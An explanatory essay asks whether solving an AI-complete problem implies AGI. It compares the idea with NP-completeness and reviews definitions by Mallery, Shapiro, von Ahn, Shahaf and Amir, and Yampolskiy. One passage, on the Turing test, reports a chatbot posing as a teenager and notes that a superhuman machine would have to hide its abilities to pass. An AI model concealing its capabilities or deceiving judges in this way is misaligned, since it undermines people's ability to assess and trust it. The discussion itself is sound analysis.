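# Does solving AI-complete problems imply artificial general intelligence?

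## What is an AI-complete problem?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an AI-complete problem is a task that people in the field consider as hard as AI as a whole. On this view, anyone who solves one has also built a machine as intelligent as a human. The usual examples are understanding ordinary language and interpreting camera images, both as well as a person does. Such a machine, which could do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual tasks a human can, is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

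The name imitates "NP-complete", from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. For NP-complete problems, "solve one and you have solved them all" is a theorem. How much of that result carries over to AI depends on what the theorem is about.

### Completeness in complexity theory

A decision problem is a yes/no question about any input of a fixed kind. One example is "Is this whole number even?", and the numbers 7 and 12 are two of its instances. Before anyone can ask how hard a problem is, its definition has to specify which inputs count and the right answer for each. In Brain Inspired's *BI 240 Cristopher Moore*, a podcast interview with a complexity researcher, the entry condition is being able to state the problem clearly as an input and a question about it.

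Complexity theorists then count the steps an algorithm needs as the input grows. They usually count for the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each length. What matters most is whether the count grows like a fixed power of the input length n (polynomial growth) or like a fixed number raised to the power n (exponential growth). For a computer that does a billion steps a second:

| Input length n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
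|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | about 1 billion | a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1 quadrillion | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The n² algorithm never takes more than ten microseconds in this table. Polynomial time is only a rough stand-in for "fast", since n¹⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ for every n from 2 to 58, but any exponential eventually outgrows any polynomial. P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

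Satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard example of a problem for which nobody has found such an algorithm. An instance is a formula that joins true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)" is true when x is true, y is false and z is true, so the answer is yes. The answer is no for a formula that requires all of "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", because each rules out one of the four possible choices for x and y. With fifty variables, there are about a quadrillion choices to try.

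Checking whether a given set of values works is much easier than searching for one, because it takes only one pass through the formula. NP is the class of decision problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can find the answer in polynomial time needs no evidence. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

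A reduction is a method for turning every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. Suppose the problem is to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Each country gets three true-or-false variables, such as "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue". These are combined into a formula with one condition per country (it is red or green or blue) and three per border (France and Spain are not both red, and likewise for green and blue). The formula can be satisfied exactly when the map can be coloured this way. A map with 10 countries and 15 borders becomes a formula with 30 variables and 55 conditions, which can be written out without knowing how to colour maps. A fast SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying such formulas, can therefore be used to colour maps quickly.

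The conversion must run in polynomial time, since otherwise it could solve the original problem by itself. If the conversion and the solver both run in polynomial time, so does the combination. For example, a conversion that squares the length of the input, followed by a solver that runs in cubic time, takes roughly n⁶ steps in total. A looser version, the Turing reduction, may call the solver many times as a subroutine, as long as the number of calls is also polynomial.

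In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. Each NP problem comes with a program that checks evidence, and a formula can describe that program's run step by step, with the evidence left as unknown variables. Some choice of values satisfies the formula exactly when some evidence would pass the check. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP, as SAT is. In 1972 Richard Karp built on Cook's argument to prove 21 problems NP-complete, including SAT. A reduction from SAT to a new problem in NP is enough to show that the new problem is NP-complete as well.

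Completeness is thus a proved relation between exactly defined problems. It holds whether or not anyone ever writes a fast SAT solver, and it doesn't restrict how such a solver would work. A short program that only manipulated formulas would be enough, since the reductions would handle the maps. If P and NP differ, the NP-complete problems are intractable, meaning that they have no polynomial-time algorithm. Even then, the result concerns the worst case, and many of the instances that people meet in practice may be easy.

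### Where the term came from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo is credited with the term "AI-complete" because of a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988), a paper by a political scientist at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Mallery names her as the first to use the term but gives no date or publication. He explains, by analogy with NP-completeness, that an AI-complete problem is as difficult as the central AI problem, which is making computers as intelligent as people.

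The footnote belongs to a passage about the computer analysis of political texts. Programs of the time counted key words, and Mallery reports that the Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 processors, could search 200 megabytes of text in 200 milliseconds. Such counts show what a speaker dwells on but not which side the speaker takes. To determine that, a program has to work out the structure of the sentences and keep track of who or what each phrase refers to, and Mallery thought that more processors would not help with this. He therefore called the understanding of text AI-complete and its full solution perhaps "quite distant". RELATUS, a system he had helped to build, had processed over a hundred pages, but only of English in a highly restricted "literal and explicit" form.

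This difficulty is different from that of SAT. Any competent programmer can write a correct SAT program in an afternoon, but it may run for longer than the age of the universe. For language, nobody knew how to write a correct program, even a slow one.

The AI of the 1980s made that gap easy to see. Its commercial success was the expert system, a program that applies rules of thumb collected from specialists. By Mallery's count, these systems had between 300 and 15,000 rules. They worked in small, closed domains and failed abruptly on cases their programmers had not foreseen. Mallery concluded that specialists' knowledge was easier to program than ordinary people's common sense. Language and vision constantly draw on common sense.

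Erik Mueller had used the term a year earlier in *Daydreaming and Computation*, his 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles. His program, DAYDREAMER, produced daydreams in English, guided by goals such as revenge and rationalisation. He described daydreaming as another AI-complete problem, meaning that if we could solve any one AI problem, we could solve all the others. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a chess program does well at one AI problem and cannot do algebra. Presumably he meant any one of the AI-complete problems.

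Most programmers probably met the term in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang edited by Eric Raymond, which first included it in 1991. The Jargon File defines an AI-complete problem as one that can't be solved without also solving the "strong AI problem", that is, building a machine as intelligent as a person. It also describes such problems more bluntly as "just too hard". Its two examples are "The Vision Problem", building a system that sees as well as a human, and "The Natural Language Problem", building one that understands and speaks as well as a human. Both look like separate modules, but according to the entry, every attempt to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need. The entry barely changed for more than a decade. The 1993, 1996 and 2003 versions have practically the same wording, apart from the year given for the latest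 failures.

Stuart Shapiro, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, gave the idea its fullest early treatment in an article for the 1992 edition of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*. His revised version, *Artificial Intelligence*, defines an area of research as AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to solving the entire AI problem, "producing a generally intelligent computer program". Roman Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) quotes four such areas from the 1992 text: natural language understanding, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. The revised article also lists learning and robotics.

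### AGI, strong AI and weak AI

These writers use different names for the machine they have in mind. Raymond's entry uses "strong AI", and Shapiro uses "a generally intelligent computer program". *AI-Complete*, by Alex_Altair and Costanza R on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, uses "artificial general intelligence" and treats "AI-hard" as a synonym of "AI-complete". In stricter usage, an AI-hard problem is at least as hard as an AI-complete one but may be beyond humans.

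The term "strong AI" causes the most trouble because it has another meaning in philosophy. John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the view that a suitably programmed computer would really understand things, as a mind does. He used "weak AI" for the use of machines to perform tasks or model thought, with no claim that they understand anything. AGI is defined by what a machine can do, so a machine that did everything a person can do but understood none of it would be AGI and also weak AI in Searle's sense. This sounds contradictory to the many people who use "weak AI" for programs that do a single job, which are better called narrow AI.

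Mallery's terms "hard AI" and "soft AI" distinguish researchers by their aims. Proponents of hard AI want a computer that can pass the Turing test by convincing an unwitting person that it is human, while proponents of soft AI want useful machines and will use any trick that works. Mallery considered this a false dichotomy, though a widely accepted one.

### Two claims under one name

Raymond's and Mueller's definitions make different claims, but they are easy to confuse because either can lead to the slogan that solving one AI-complete problem solves AI. Under Raymond's definition, in the Jargon File, only a system that already has general intelligence could solve an AI-complete problem. This is the "requires AGI" reading. Under the definition in Mueller's thesis, a solver for one AI-complete task can be turned into a solver for all the others. This is the "converts to everything" reading.

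A task could require AGI without other problems being convertible into it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that rating jokes from one to ten exactly as an audience would takes a full grasp of human life. The task would then require AGI, but a machine that output only perfect ratings would be no obvious help to someone who needed a contract translated. Now suppose that a machine answers written questions as well as any person, by a method that nobody would call general intelligence. If people can put their other problems to it as written questions, then many problems can be converted into question answering, even though that task doesn't require AGI.

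Only the "converts to everything" reading resembles NP-completeness. Cook's theorem shows that anyone with a SAT solver, however it works, could use it to solve any problem in NP, such as map colouring, by translating that problem into SAT. The solver need not already be able to colour maps. The "requires AGI" reading is a claim about how the solver works internally, or at least about its other abilities, and complexity theory has no counterpart to that.

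The readings also differ in what evidence would show that a task is not AI-complete. If "AI-complete" means "requires AGI", any machine that solves an AI-complete task is an AGI by definition, and the only open question is whether a given task deserves the label. A single machine that does the task without being generally capable shows that the task does not. Under the "converts to everything" reading, that machine is not a counterexample, because the task's status depends on whether anyone can turn the machine, with reasonable effort, into one that does the other tasks.

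Shapiro uses the word "equivalent," so he needs to show both that solving the problem implies general intelligence and that general intelligence implies solving the problem. His reasons do not always support both. He argues that an intelligent robot must cope with new circumstances, so it must be able to solve problems and learn. That shows at most that robotics requires general abilities. On vision, he argues that if "interpreting" an image is taken broadly enough, a correct interpretation implies general intelligence, but this conclusion depends on the broad definition. His argument about problem solving also depends on a broad definition, since any area of AI consists of problems to be solved. His case for language is stronger. People have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into words, and understanding words takes encyclopedic knowledge, so he concludes that a complete language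 system would be a complete intelligent system. But he does not show that a system with this knowledge could do everything that people do with it. His argument about learning comes closest to Mueller's idea. Shapiro asks why one would build an intelligent system when one could build a learning system and send it to school. School is then the conversion, though it is far vaguer than the recipe that turns maps into formulas.

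That vagueness is the main obstacle to taking the analogy literally. Mueller's one-line explanation gives no conversion from daydreaming to any other problem. Shapiro points out that no one has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so there can be none for programs either, and without criteria there is no exact problem to reduce from or to. Alex_Altair and Costanza R note that people mostly use the term as a qualitative description of a problem's difficulty. Yampolskiy's 2012 formal definition follows the "converts to everything" reading. It requires that humans can solve the problem and that every other problem humans can solve converts into it in polynomial time.

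## Can AI-completeness be defined as strictly as NP-completeness?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, each decision problem corresponds to a set. For example, "Is this number prime?" corresponds to the set of prime numbers. Nobody has written down the set that corresponds to understanding English. Between 2003 and 2012, computer scientists made four attempts to define AI-completeness despite this, and all four definitions refer to people.

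### Hardness by agreement

The first attempt came from computer security. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, set out a theory of tests that most people can pass and current programs can't, such as reading distorted words on a website. To argue that programs would fail such a test, they had to base it on a hard problem, much as some encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

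"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is a set of instances, such as images of distorted words, D is a probability distribution that sets how often each instance appears, and f gives the right answer for each one. Some fraction of the human population, however small, must answer correctly with a probability above a threshold δ. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it is right with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ. If δ is 0.9 and τ is one second, a program that always answers within a second and is right 93% of the time has solved the problem. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

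Von Ahn and colleagues' definition of a hard AI problem is precise enough for complexity theory until its last clause, once someone has collected the images and answers. That clause depends on opinion, because it requires the AI community to agree that a solution is hard to find. Yampolskiy describes this as democratic consensus. He also objects that the definition ignores the time needed for a solution, but this is true only for humans. The definition would accept people who needed hundreds of years, but it limits the program's running time to τ.

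They defend the consensus clause by comparing it to cryptographers' assumption that nobody can factor integers of a certain length. They doubt that anything stronger is possible because they regard the human brain as a program that passes the test, so nobody could prove that no program passes. They concede that the comparison with cryptography is weaker in one respect. When factoring 1,024-bit numbers becomes feasible, users can move to 2,048 bits, but they have no equivalent way to make a distorted word harder. The best substitute is to repeat the test. Requiring two passes in a row would cut a program's pass rate from 10% to 1%, but it would also cut a person's from 90% to 81%.

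Unlike NP-completeness, this kind of hardness can be lost as programs improve. Programs have since learned to read distorted words, so that problem is no longer hard, although S, D and f have not changed. The scheme also doesn't define completeness. Von Ahn and colleagues do require a reduction, since any program that beats a CAPTCHA must be usable as a subroutine for solving the AI problem behind it, but this links one test to one problem. They claimed no more than that and asked readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye". Šekrst (2020), in *AI-Completeness*, thinks it needs philosophical inspection because people expect so much to follow from solving such a problem.

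### Human work and machine work

Complexity theorists reason about problems they can't solve by imagining an oracle, a subroutine that answers any question of a given kind in a single step, and asking what a computer could do with its help. In 2007 Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir replaced the oracle with a human and called the result a human-assisted Turing machine, after the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

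Yampolskiy reports that Shahaf and Amir model the human as a collection of languages. A language is a set of strings for which the answer is yes, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. In the simplest version, the human decides in constant time whether a string belongs to a language. Shahaf and Amir also describe humans who take longer on longer strings, who are right only with some probability, and who do better when paid.

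The cost of a computation is then a pair, ⟨human work, machine work⟩. Their conversation example shows how it behaves. Suppose that a judge types n sentences of ordinary length and a machine has to reply to each, which it does by passing the sentence to a human and copying the answer back. If the human remembers the conversation, the machine forwards n sentences. If the human forgets everything between queries, the machine has to resend the history each time. By the judge's third sentence it must send five sentences (three from the judge and two earlier replies), and in general the total is 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1), which is n². In the last version the human also forgets but needs time to read, so the human's work grows to n² as well. Šekrst gives the resulting costs, where O(n) means "at most proportional to n":

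| The human… | Human work | Machine work | Sentences sent for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| remembers the conversation | O(n) | O(n) | 100 |
| forgets it, reads instantly | O(n) | O(n²) | 10,000 |
| forgets it, reads at normal speed | O(n²) | O(n²) | 10,000 |

In all three versions the machine only relays messages, and the human's share of the work grows with the length of the conversation. For optical character recognition, which turns printed or handwritten pages into text, Šekrst thinks the likely cost is ⟨O(1), polynomial⟩, so the human's share stays constant however much text there is. Progress in AI would shrink the first term, the human's share.

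This attempt has the soundest mathematics of the four because it treats the human as a parameter. Once someone lists the languages that the human decides, the rest can be proved. But nobody can supply that list, and the table shows how much depends on small assumptions about memory and reading. The pair also measures how much human help a problem needs, not whether solving it would help with other problems. Shahaf and Amir did propose some conversions between problems, for example from understanding written language to understanding speech, using software that reads text aloud.

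Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010), in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, came closer to the structure of NP-completeness. According to Yampolskiy, they call a problem AGI-bound if solving it requires human-level intelligence, and AGI-hard if it is at least as hard as every AGI-bound problem. They class all other problems as non-AGI-bound and of no interest to AGI researchers. AGI-bound problems thus take the place that NP has in the definition of NP-hardness.

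Defining AI-complete problems as those that require AGI makes membership almost impossible to prove. Anyone can show that a problem is in NP by writing a polynomial-time program that checks the evidence. To show that translation requires AGI, someone would have to prove that no system without human-level intelligence could translate, and there is no known method for proving that.

### Yampolskiy's proof

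In *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, John McCarthy (2007) called AI-completeness a worthwhile notion even though nobody had proved any problem AI-complete. Yampolskiy tried to supply the missing proof in a 2012 paper.

Yampolskiy's definition starts from a human oracle, treated as a function in an ordinary computer program. The program passes it a string, cooperative people look at the string, and the function returns their answer as another string. One version, HumanBest, pools all human minds, so it has every mental ability that any person has. The other, HumanAverage, returns the average of everyone's answers. A computer may help only with the format, for instance by playing a video that arrives as a string of bits. Yampolskiy warns that with any further help, the oracle would have the computer's abilities as well as the people's.

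An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. It is AI-easy if a polynomial-time program with an oracle for some AI problem could solve it.

The term "AI-easy" is misleading because it means only "no harder than the AI problems". Every AI-complete problem is also AI-easy, since a program can solve it by querying an oracle for that same problem.

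Yampolskiy then proves that the Turing test is AI-complete. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Yampolskiy first shows that the human oracle can solve the test, which he considers trivial because the test requires human-like performance and the oracle produces it by definition. He then converts every other AI problem into the test. To decide whether a film review is favourable, for example, the judge sends the review as a message, preceded by the question "Is this review favourable?", and the reply is the solution. Copying the review takes time proportional to its length, so the conversion runs in polynomial time. The same method works for any other problem with a different opening question.

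Yampolskiy starts with the Turing test as his first AI-complete problem and reaches others by reduction, as Karp did for NP-complete problems. Anyone with a perfect question-answering machine could pass the Turing test by turning each message from the judge into a question and sending back the answer. The questions must be able to refer to earlier parts of the conversation. Yampolskiy thinks stand-alone questions were already within reach of IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Anyone with a perfect speech-understanding machine could in turn answer written questions by feeding them through text-to-speech software. He concludes that question answering and speech understanding are both AI-complete. The second reduction works only if "understanding" a spoken question includes answering it, since a machine that just transcribed speech would only return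 the written question.

Chess fails his test because a position on a standard board holds too little information to encode a judge's question. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position holds fewer than 250 bits, or about 30 characters of text, even counting details such as whose turn it is.

Yampolskiy gives programming a different label because it is at least as hard as the Turing test but, he argues, not an AI problem. He defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into code that meets all the requirements, including unstated ones such as a reasonable response time. A perfect programmer could pass the Turing test by writing, for each message, a program that outputs the reply an average human would give. He says programming is not an AI problem because humans can't complete every assignment, and his example is "Write a program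 to pass Turing Test". That example depended on what people could do in 2012. "Write a program that prints whether P equals NP" is more durable, since one of two one-line programs is correct and nobody knows which.

The line between AI-complete and AI-hard therefore depends on the limits of human ability. Yampolskiy later argued in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that humans are not general intelligences, so a human-level machine would fall short of AGI. Under the more common definition of AGI, which takes the human range of abilities as the standard, human-level AI and AGI are the same.

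### How much of the proof can be repaired

The first step of the proof has a problem if the oracle is HumanBest, because HumanBest would fail the Turing test. It can translate a Finnish contract, prove a theorem in algebraic geometry, and do everything else that anyone can do. A judge who tried a few such questions would soon realise that no single person was answering.

The second step fails for a related reason. If the judge asks for a translation of the contract, the machine can pass by replying "Sorry, I don't know any Finnish", because most people would say the same, and the contract stays untranslated. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English. It convinced 33% of the judges in one contest that it was human, because they forgave its mistakes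 and gaps in knowledge. The paper also notes that a machine with superhuman abilities would have to hide them to pass.

HumanAverage looks more like a person, but the average answer to most specialist questions is wrong, so those questions would no longer count as AI problems. It is also unclear what the average of a million translations would be, though Yampolskiy suggests that methods for combining a crowd's judgements could replace it.

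Requiring the machine to answer as well as the best-qualified person would, without having to pass for a person, closes this gap. HumanBest then meets the standard, and polite refusals don't. This turns the Turing test into question answering, which should have been the first AI-complete problem in the chain. Pooling also needs a rule for disagreements, since the pool contains both answers to most hard yes/no questions. Shahaf and Amir's model suggests one: it credits the human with whole languages, each with a probability of being right, so somebody who always says yes gets no credit for being right by luck.

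A second objection is that the human oracle has no mathematical description. This is less serious than it sounds, because theorists routinely reason about oracles for problems that no program can solve. But the oracle's answers must be fixed, and people's answers depend on who they are and on when and how they are asked. Specifying a named panel, a date, a set of instances and a pass mark would fix the answers, much as the CAPTCHA triple does, but any result would then hold only for those instances in those proportions. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) proves something similar about AGI itself. In its framework, no notion of AGI is independent of the distribution of tasks, and arbitrarily small changes to that distribution can make a system lose its AGI status.

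It may be possible to prove things about human ability without fully describing it. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan define human-level reasoning as always matching or exceeding human capability. This definition only compares a system with people, but it is exact enough for them to prove that human-level reasoning conflicts with accuracy and trust, as they define those terms. A full description could be a long way off. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that specifying the limits of human cognition to a machine is itself AI-hard, because a machine with that specification would know how people answer and could pass the Turing test.

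A more serious problem for the definition is that human beings are finite. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in eighty years, so there is a longest question that a person can take in, and only finitely many questions up to that length. In principle, a program could store the answers to all of them in a table. The table would be far larger than the universe, but its size is a constant, and constants do not affect whether a program runs in polynomial time. A conversion program could therefore look up the answer to any AI problem without using the problem it was supposed to convert to. Every AI problem would then be AI-complete, including noughts and crosses. The argument that chess is not AI-complete because a chessboard holds limited information would also fail, since a human life holds limited information too.

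The obvious repair is to idealise human ability, as cognitive scientists who apply complexity theory to the mind do when they assume that people could in principle handle inputs of any length. Too much idealisation, however, would leave no AI-complete problems. A person with unlimited time, paper and patience can carry out any algorithm by hand, so the AI problems would include every problem that a computer can solve. No problem in that set is hard enough for all the others to be converted into it in polynomial time, because for any given running time some solvable problems need more.

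A workable definition of AI-completeness uses an imaginary person who accepts inputs of any length and has polynomial time to respond. Even this definition fails to separate tasks if a polynomial-time program could imitate that person, because all the AI problems would then be in P. Theorists would have to use weaker reductions, as they already do when they compare problems inside P.

The last gap, which is easy to close, is that the Turing test is a conversation with a judge, whereas a reduction needs a problem with inputs and answers. Shahaf and Amir's forgetful human receives the whole transcript at each turn and returns the next sentence. This is a function from one string to another, and a conversation is a series of calls to it. Many replies may be acceptable at each turn, but complexity theorists have ways of handling problems with several right answers.

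The judge also needs a definition, because the outcome of the test can depend on it. *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (Chutchev, 2010) models the judge, the hidden person and the machine under test as Turing machines, the first two possibly with oracles. If the judge and the person are both ordinary computable machines, some machine can pass while ignoring everything the judge types. The judge and the person follow fixed rules, so their whole conversation is determined in advance, and the machine only has to recite the person's half. A suitable recitation exists for each pair of judge and person, but no program can find it for every pair. If the person has a suitable oracle that no program can replace, a judge who sends only blank messages can expose every machine.

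A judge who chose questions at random would defeat the recitation. Theorists study such exchanges as interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a more powerful party and has only a small chance of being fooled. Yampolskiy mentions that others have treated the Turing test this way. But the checker in an interactive proof is a fully specified program, whereas the judge in the Turing test is another human with no mathematical description.

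Together, these repairs would yield a correct theorem. The AI-complete problem would be "Given some instructions, an input and a time limit, what would the imaginary person answer?" But the theorem would be nearly a tautology, because this problem already contains every other AI problem. In *AI-completeness*, another post in the mailing-list thread, joeshipman (2007) called Turing's game "practically the definition of AI-complete".

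NP has a similar problem: "Given a program that checks evidence, an input and a time limit, is there any evidence that would pass within the limit?" If the time limit is written as a row of strokes, so that longer limits make longer inputs, this is NP-complete almost by definition. Cook's theorem is remarkable because SAT is defined without programs or time limits, yet it can encode all of NP. The equivalent for AI would be a proof that an independently defined task, such as captioning photographs, can encode everything else that people can do. Yampolskiy's reductions don't show this, since his speech understanding problem is question answering with the questions read aloud.

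McCarthy proposed a candidate with an independent definition. The problem is to decide whether a sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical statements, is valid, meaning true however one interprets its symbols. He argued that an oracle that could do this and also find the objects whose existence a sentence asserts would let people solve any problem they can formulate in the logic. No program can decide validity for all sentences, so unless people can do what programs can't, the problem is at best AI-hard. The larger difficulty is formulating problems in logic. Before the oracle could help with the Finnish contract, someone would have to write the exact definition of a correct translation that was missing in the first place.

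Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, the post that opened the thread, replaces conversion with a looser criterion. A problem is AI-complete if the methods that produced a machine for it would also produce machines for every other problem that requires intelligence. Noughts and crosses is clearly not AI-complete, because the methods that solve it give no clue about how to build a machine that does original mathematics. Chow expected chess to turn out the same way without any significant new ideas. He thought Go a better candidate, since the best programs of the time were "hopelessly bad" at it, but he doubted that one too. His definition is probably closer to what most researchers mean by the term than any of the four formal schemes. It is also the hardest to make strict, because "the methods" used to build a machine are not a mathematical object, and people can only find out whether they carry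 over to other problems by trying.

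## Would a fast solution to an AI-complete problem amount to AGI?

By Chow's criterion, people who had solved one AI-complete problem would still have to apply their methods to the next one. Yampolskiy's 2012 definition is stronger because the solver itself would do the other tasks, a claim based on a short derivation.

### From one problem to all the others

Suppose a program solves an AI-complete problem C in polynomial time. Let A be any other AI problem, meaning one that the human oracle can solve. By definition, a polynomial-time conversion turns every instance of A into an instance of C, which the program can then solve. Both steps take polynomial time, so the combination does too, and A is in P. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst present the same argument as a textbook theorem about any two decision problems.

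The theorem covers yes/no questions, while the human oracle returns whole strings. This makes little difference, because a program can recover a string one bit at a time by asking questions such as "Is the fortieth bit of the answer a 1?"

A fast solution to an AI-hard problem, such as programming, would have the same effect. The reverse doesn't hold, since a fast question-answering machine would not help with programming assignments that no human can complete.

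If every AI problem is in P, each has its own fast program, whereas AGI is a single machine that handles them all. But one program is enough, because "Given some instructions, an input and a time limit, what would the imaginary person answer?" is itself an AI problem. It converts into C like the rest, so one conversion and one solver for C can together answer anything that the person could answer. In theory, then, the inference to AGI looks nearly complete.

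### Why every problem would become AI-complete

Suppose that all AI problems are in P, including "Is this film review favourable?" and "Is this whole number even?" To convert the first question into the second, a program can classify the review in polynomial time, then output 12 if it is favourable and 7 if it isn't. The number is even exactly when the review is favourable. The same method works for any two yes/no problems in P, as long as the second has at least one yes instance and one no instance. So checking whether a number is even would be AI-complete.

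NP-completeness would collapse in the same way if P equalled NP. Every problem in NP would then be NP-complete, except the two whose answer is always yes or always no. University of Chicago's *Homework 9* (2017) sets the proof as an exercise. Yampolskiy's definitions don't need these exceptions because he allows Turing reductions, in which a program may call a solver but doesn't have to.

A fast solution to an AI-complete problem does not always amount to AGI. If a fast program for question answering exists, then checking whether a number is even is AI-complete, because the conversion from question answering to evenness checking can do all the work of answering the question. Every computer can already check evenness quickly, and nobody would call that AGI.

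Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concludes that, in general, reductions must be weaker than the class of problems they compare. Theorists who want to identify the hardest problems in P therefore often limit a reduction's working memory to an amount proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, that is a small multiple of 20 bits, enough to store a few positions in the input. Most theorists believe, without proof, that a machine with so little memory can't solve every problem in P by itself. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, cover the problems that are complete under these stricter reductions, all of which seem hard to split among many processors.

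Aaronson applies the same principle to an old philosophical argument that a waterfall can count as playing chess if its states are suitably labeled. To get a move from the waterfall, someone would have to translate the chess position into a state of the water and translate the final state back into a move. He conjectures that any program able to do these translations could play equally well without the waterfall.

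Weaker reductions, which can use only enough memory to mark a few places in the input, would repair part of Yampolskiy's scheme. Question answering would stay AI-complete, because his conversion only copies the input after an opening question. Checking whether a number is even would no longer be AI-complete, unless, contrary to common belief, every problem in P can be solved with that little memory. But the imaginary person, given enough paper, can work through any polynomial-time program by hand, so if the AI problems are all in P, they are exactly the problems in P. The hardest problems in P would then be AI-complete, including the problem of working out a circuit's output from its logic gates and the signals on its input wires.

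Any programmer can write a fast program that computes a circuit's output from its input signals. To use it to decide whether a film review is favourable, one would take a program that already makes that decision, write it out as a circuit, and feed in the review as signals. Only someone who has such a program can do this, and for them it is routine.

The useful conversions are therefore those that people can write down without knowing how to solve the original problem. Translating maps into formulas qualifies, since it takes no skill at colouring maps, and so does Yampolskiy's copying of questions. But his definition requires only that some conversion exists, which is a much weaker condition.

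### Polynomial time can be far too slow

Suppose somebody had a polynomial-time program for question answering that took n¹⁰ steps. The table compares it with an exponential-time program that takes 1.01ⁿ steps, with both running on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second.

| Input length n | Time for n¹⁰ steps | Time for 1.01ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 seconds | instant (3 steps) |
| 1,000 | 32,000 years | instant (about 21,000 steps) |
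| 5,000 | 310 billion years | 67 minutes |
| 10,000 | 320 trillion years | 520 quadrillion years |

The polynomial program would need 32,000 years on a supercomputer to answer an input of a thousand characters, the length of a long paragraph. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the fastest machine in the November 2026 ranking did about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and only five machines reached 10¹⁸. The exponential program becomes slower than the polynomial one at about 9,200 characters, where both would take more than 100 trillion years.

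Conversions can make a practical solver impractical. A solver that takes n⁵ steps would take a thousandth of a second on a thousand-character question. If a conversion first squared the question's length, the same solver would take 32,000 years.

Complexity theorists recognize that an exponential algorithm can be faster than a polynomial one at practical input sizes. Aaronson gives the example of running times of 1.00000001ⁿ and n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He still defends the convention of treating polynomial time as efficient and exponential time as inefficient, because polynomial algorithms have mostly turned out to be fast in practice and exponential ones slow. He lists the reason for this among the questions that philosophers should work on. Kurt Gödel set a stricter condition in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that raised what amounts to the P versus NP question. He wrote that a machine that found proofs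 of length n in about Kn or Kn² steps, for some constant K, could take over the mathematician's mental work on yes/no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Theorists later widened his condition to any fixed power of n, which is what membership in P guarantees.

The convention fits human tasks even less well, because people only ask questions of modest length. Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to conversations of any length, since human conversational capacity is finite. To the extent that it does, he wants to know whether the computation required grows polynomially or exponentially. That growth rate describes what happens at large sizes, but the 1.01ⁿ program could answer any question of up to 4,000 characters within a second, and this would not prove that question answering is in P. A solution that is fast in the theorist's sense is neither necessary nor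 sufficient for a useful machine.

### A fast program may exist that nobody can find

A problem is in P if a fast program for it exists, even if nobody knows which program that is. For example, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers whether P equals NP, but nobody knows which.

Brains give some reason to think that a fast program for the AI problems exists. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, by Aaronson's figures, and it answers most questions in seconds. If cognition is a kind of computation, then a device of modest size already does it, and a program presumably could too. This doesn't prove that the AI problems are in P, because a brain is finite and P concerns inputs of any length. But anyone who accepts the argument should also accept that the problems were in P in 1950, when nobody had anything close to AGI.

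The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate a brain efficiently, but humans might never be able to write the program. Evolution produced brains, so a search can succeed, though it took about four billion years. Leslie Valiant has begun a mathematical theory of what evolution can achieve in a polynomial number of generations. Aaronson thinks we are nowhere near being able to use it to calculate whether four billion years was a reasonable time for a brain to evolve.

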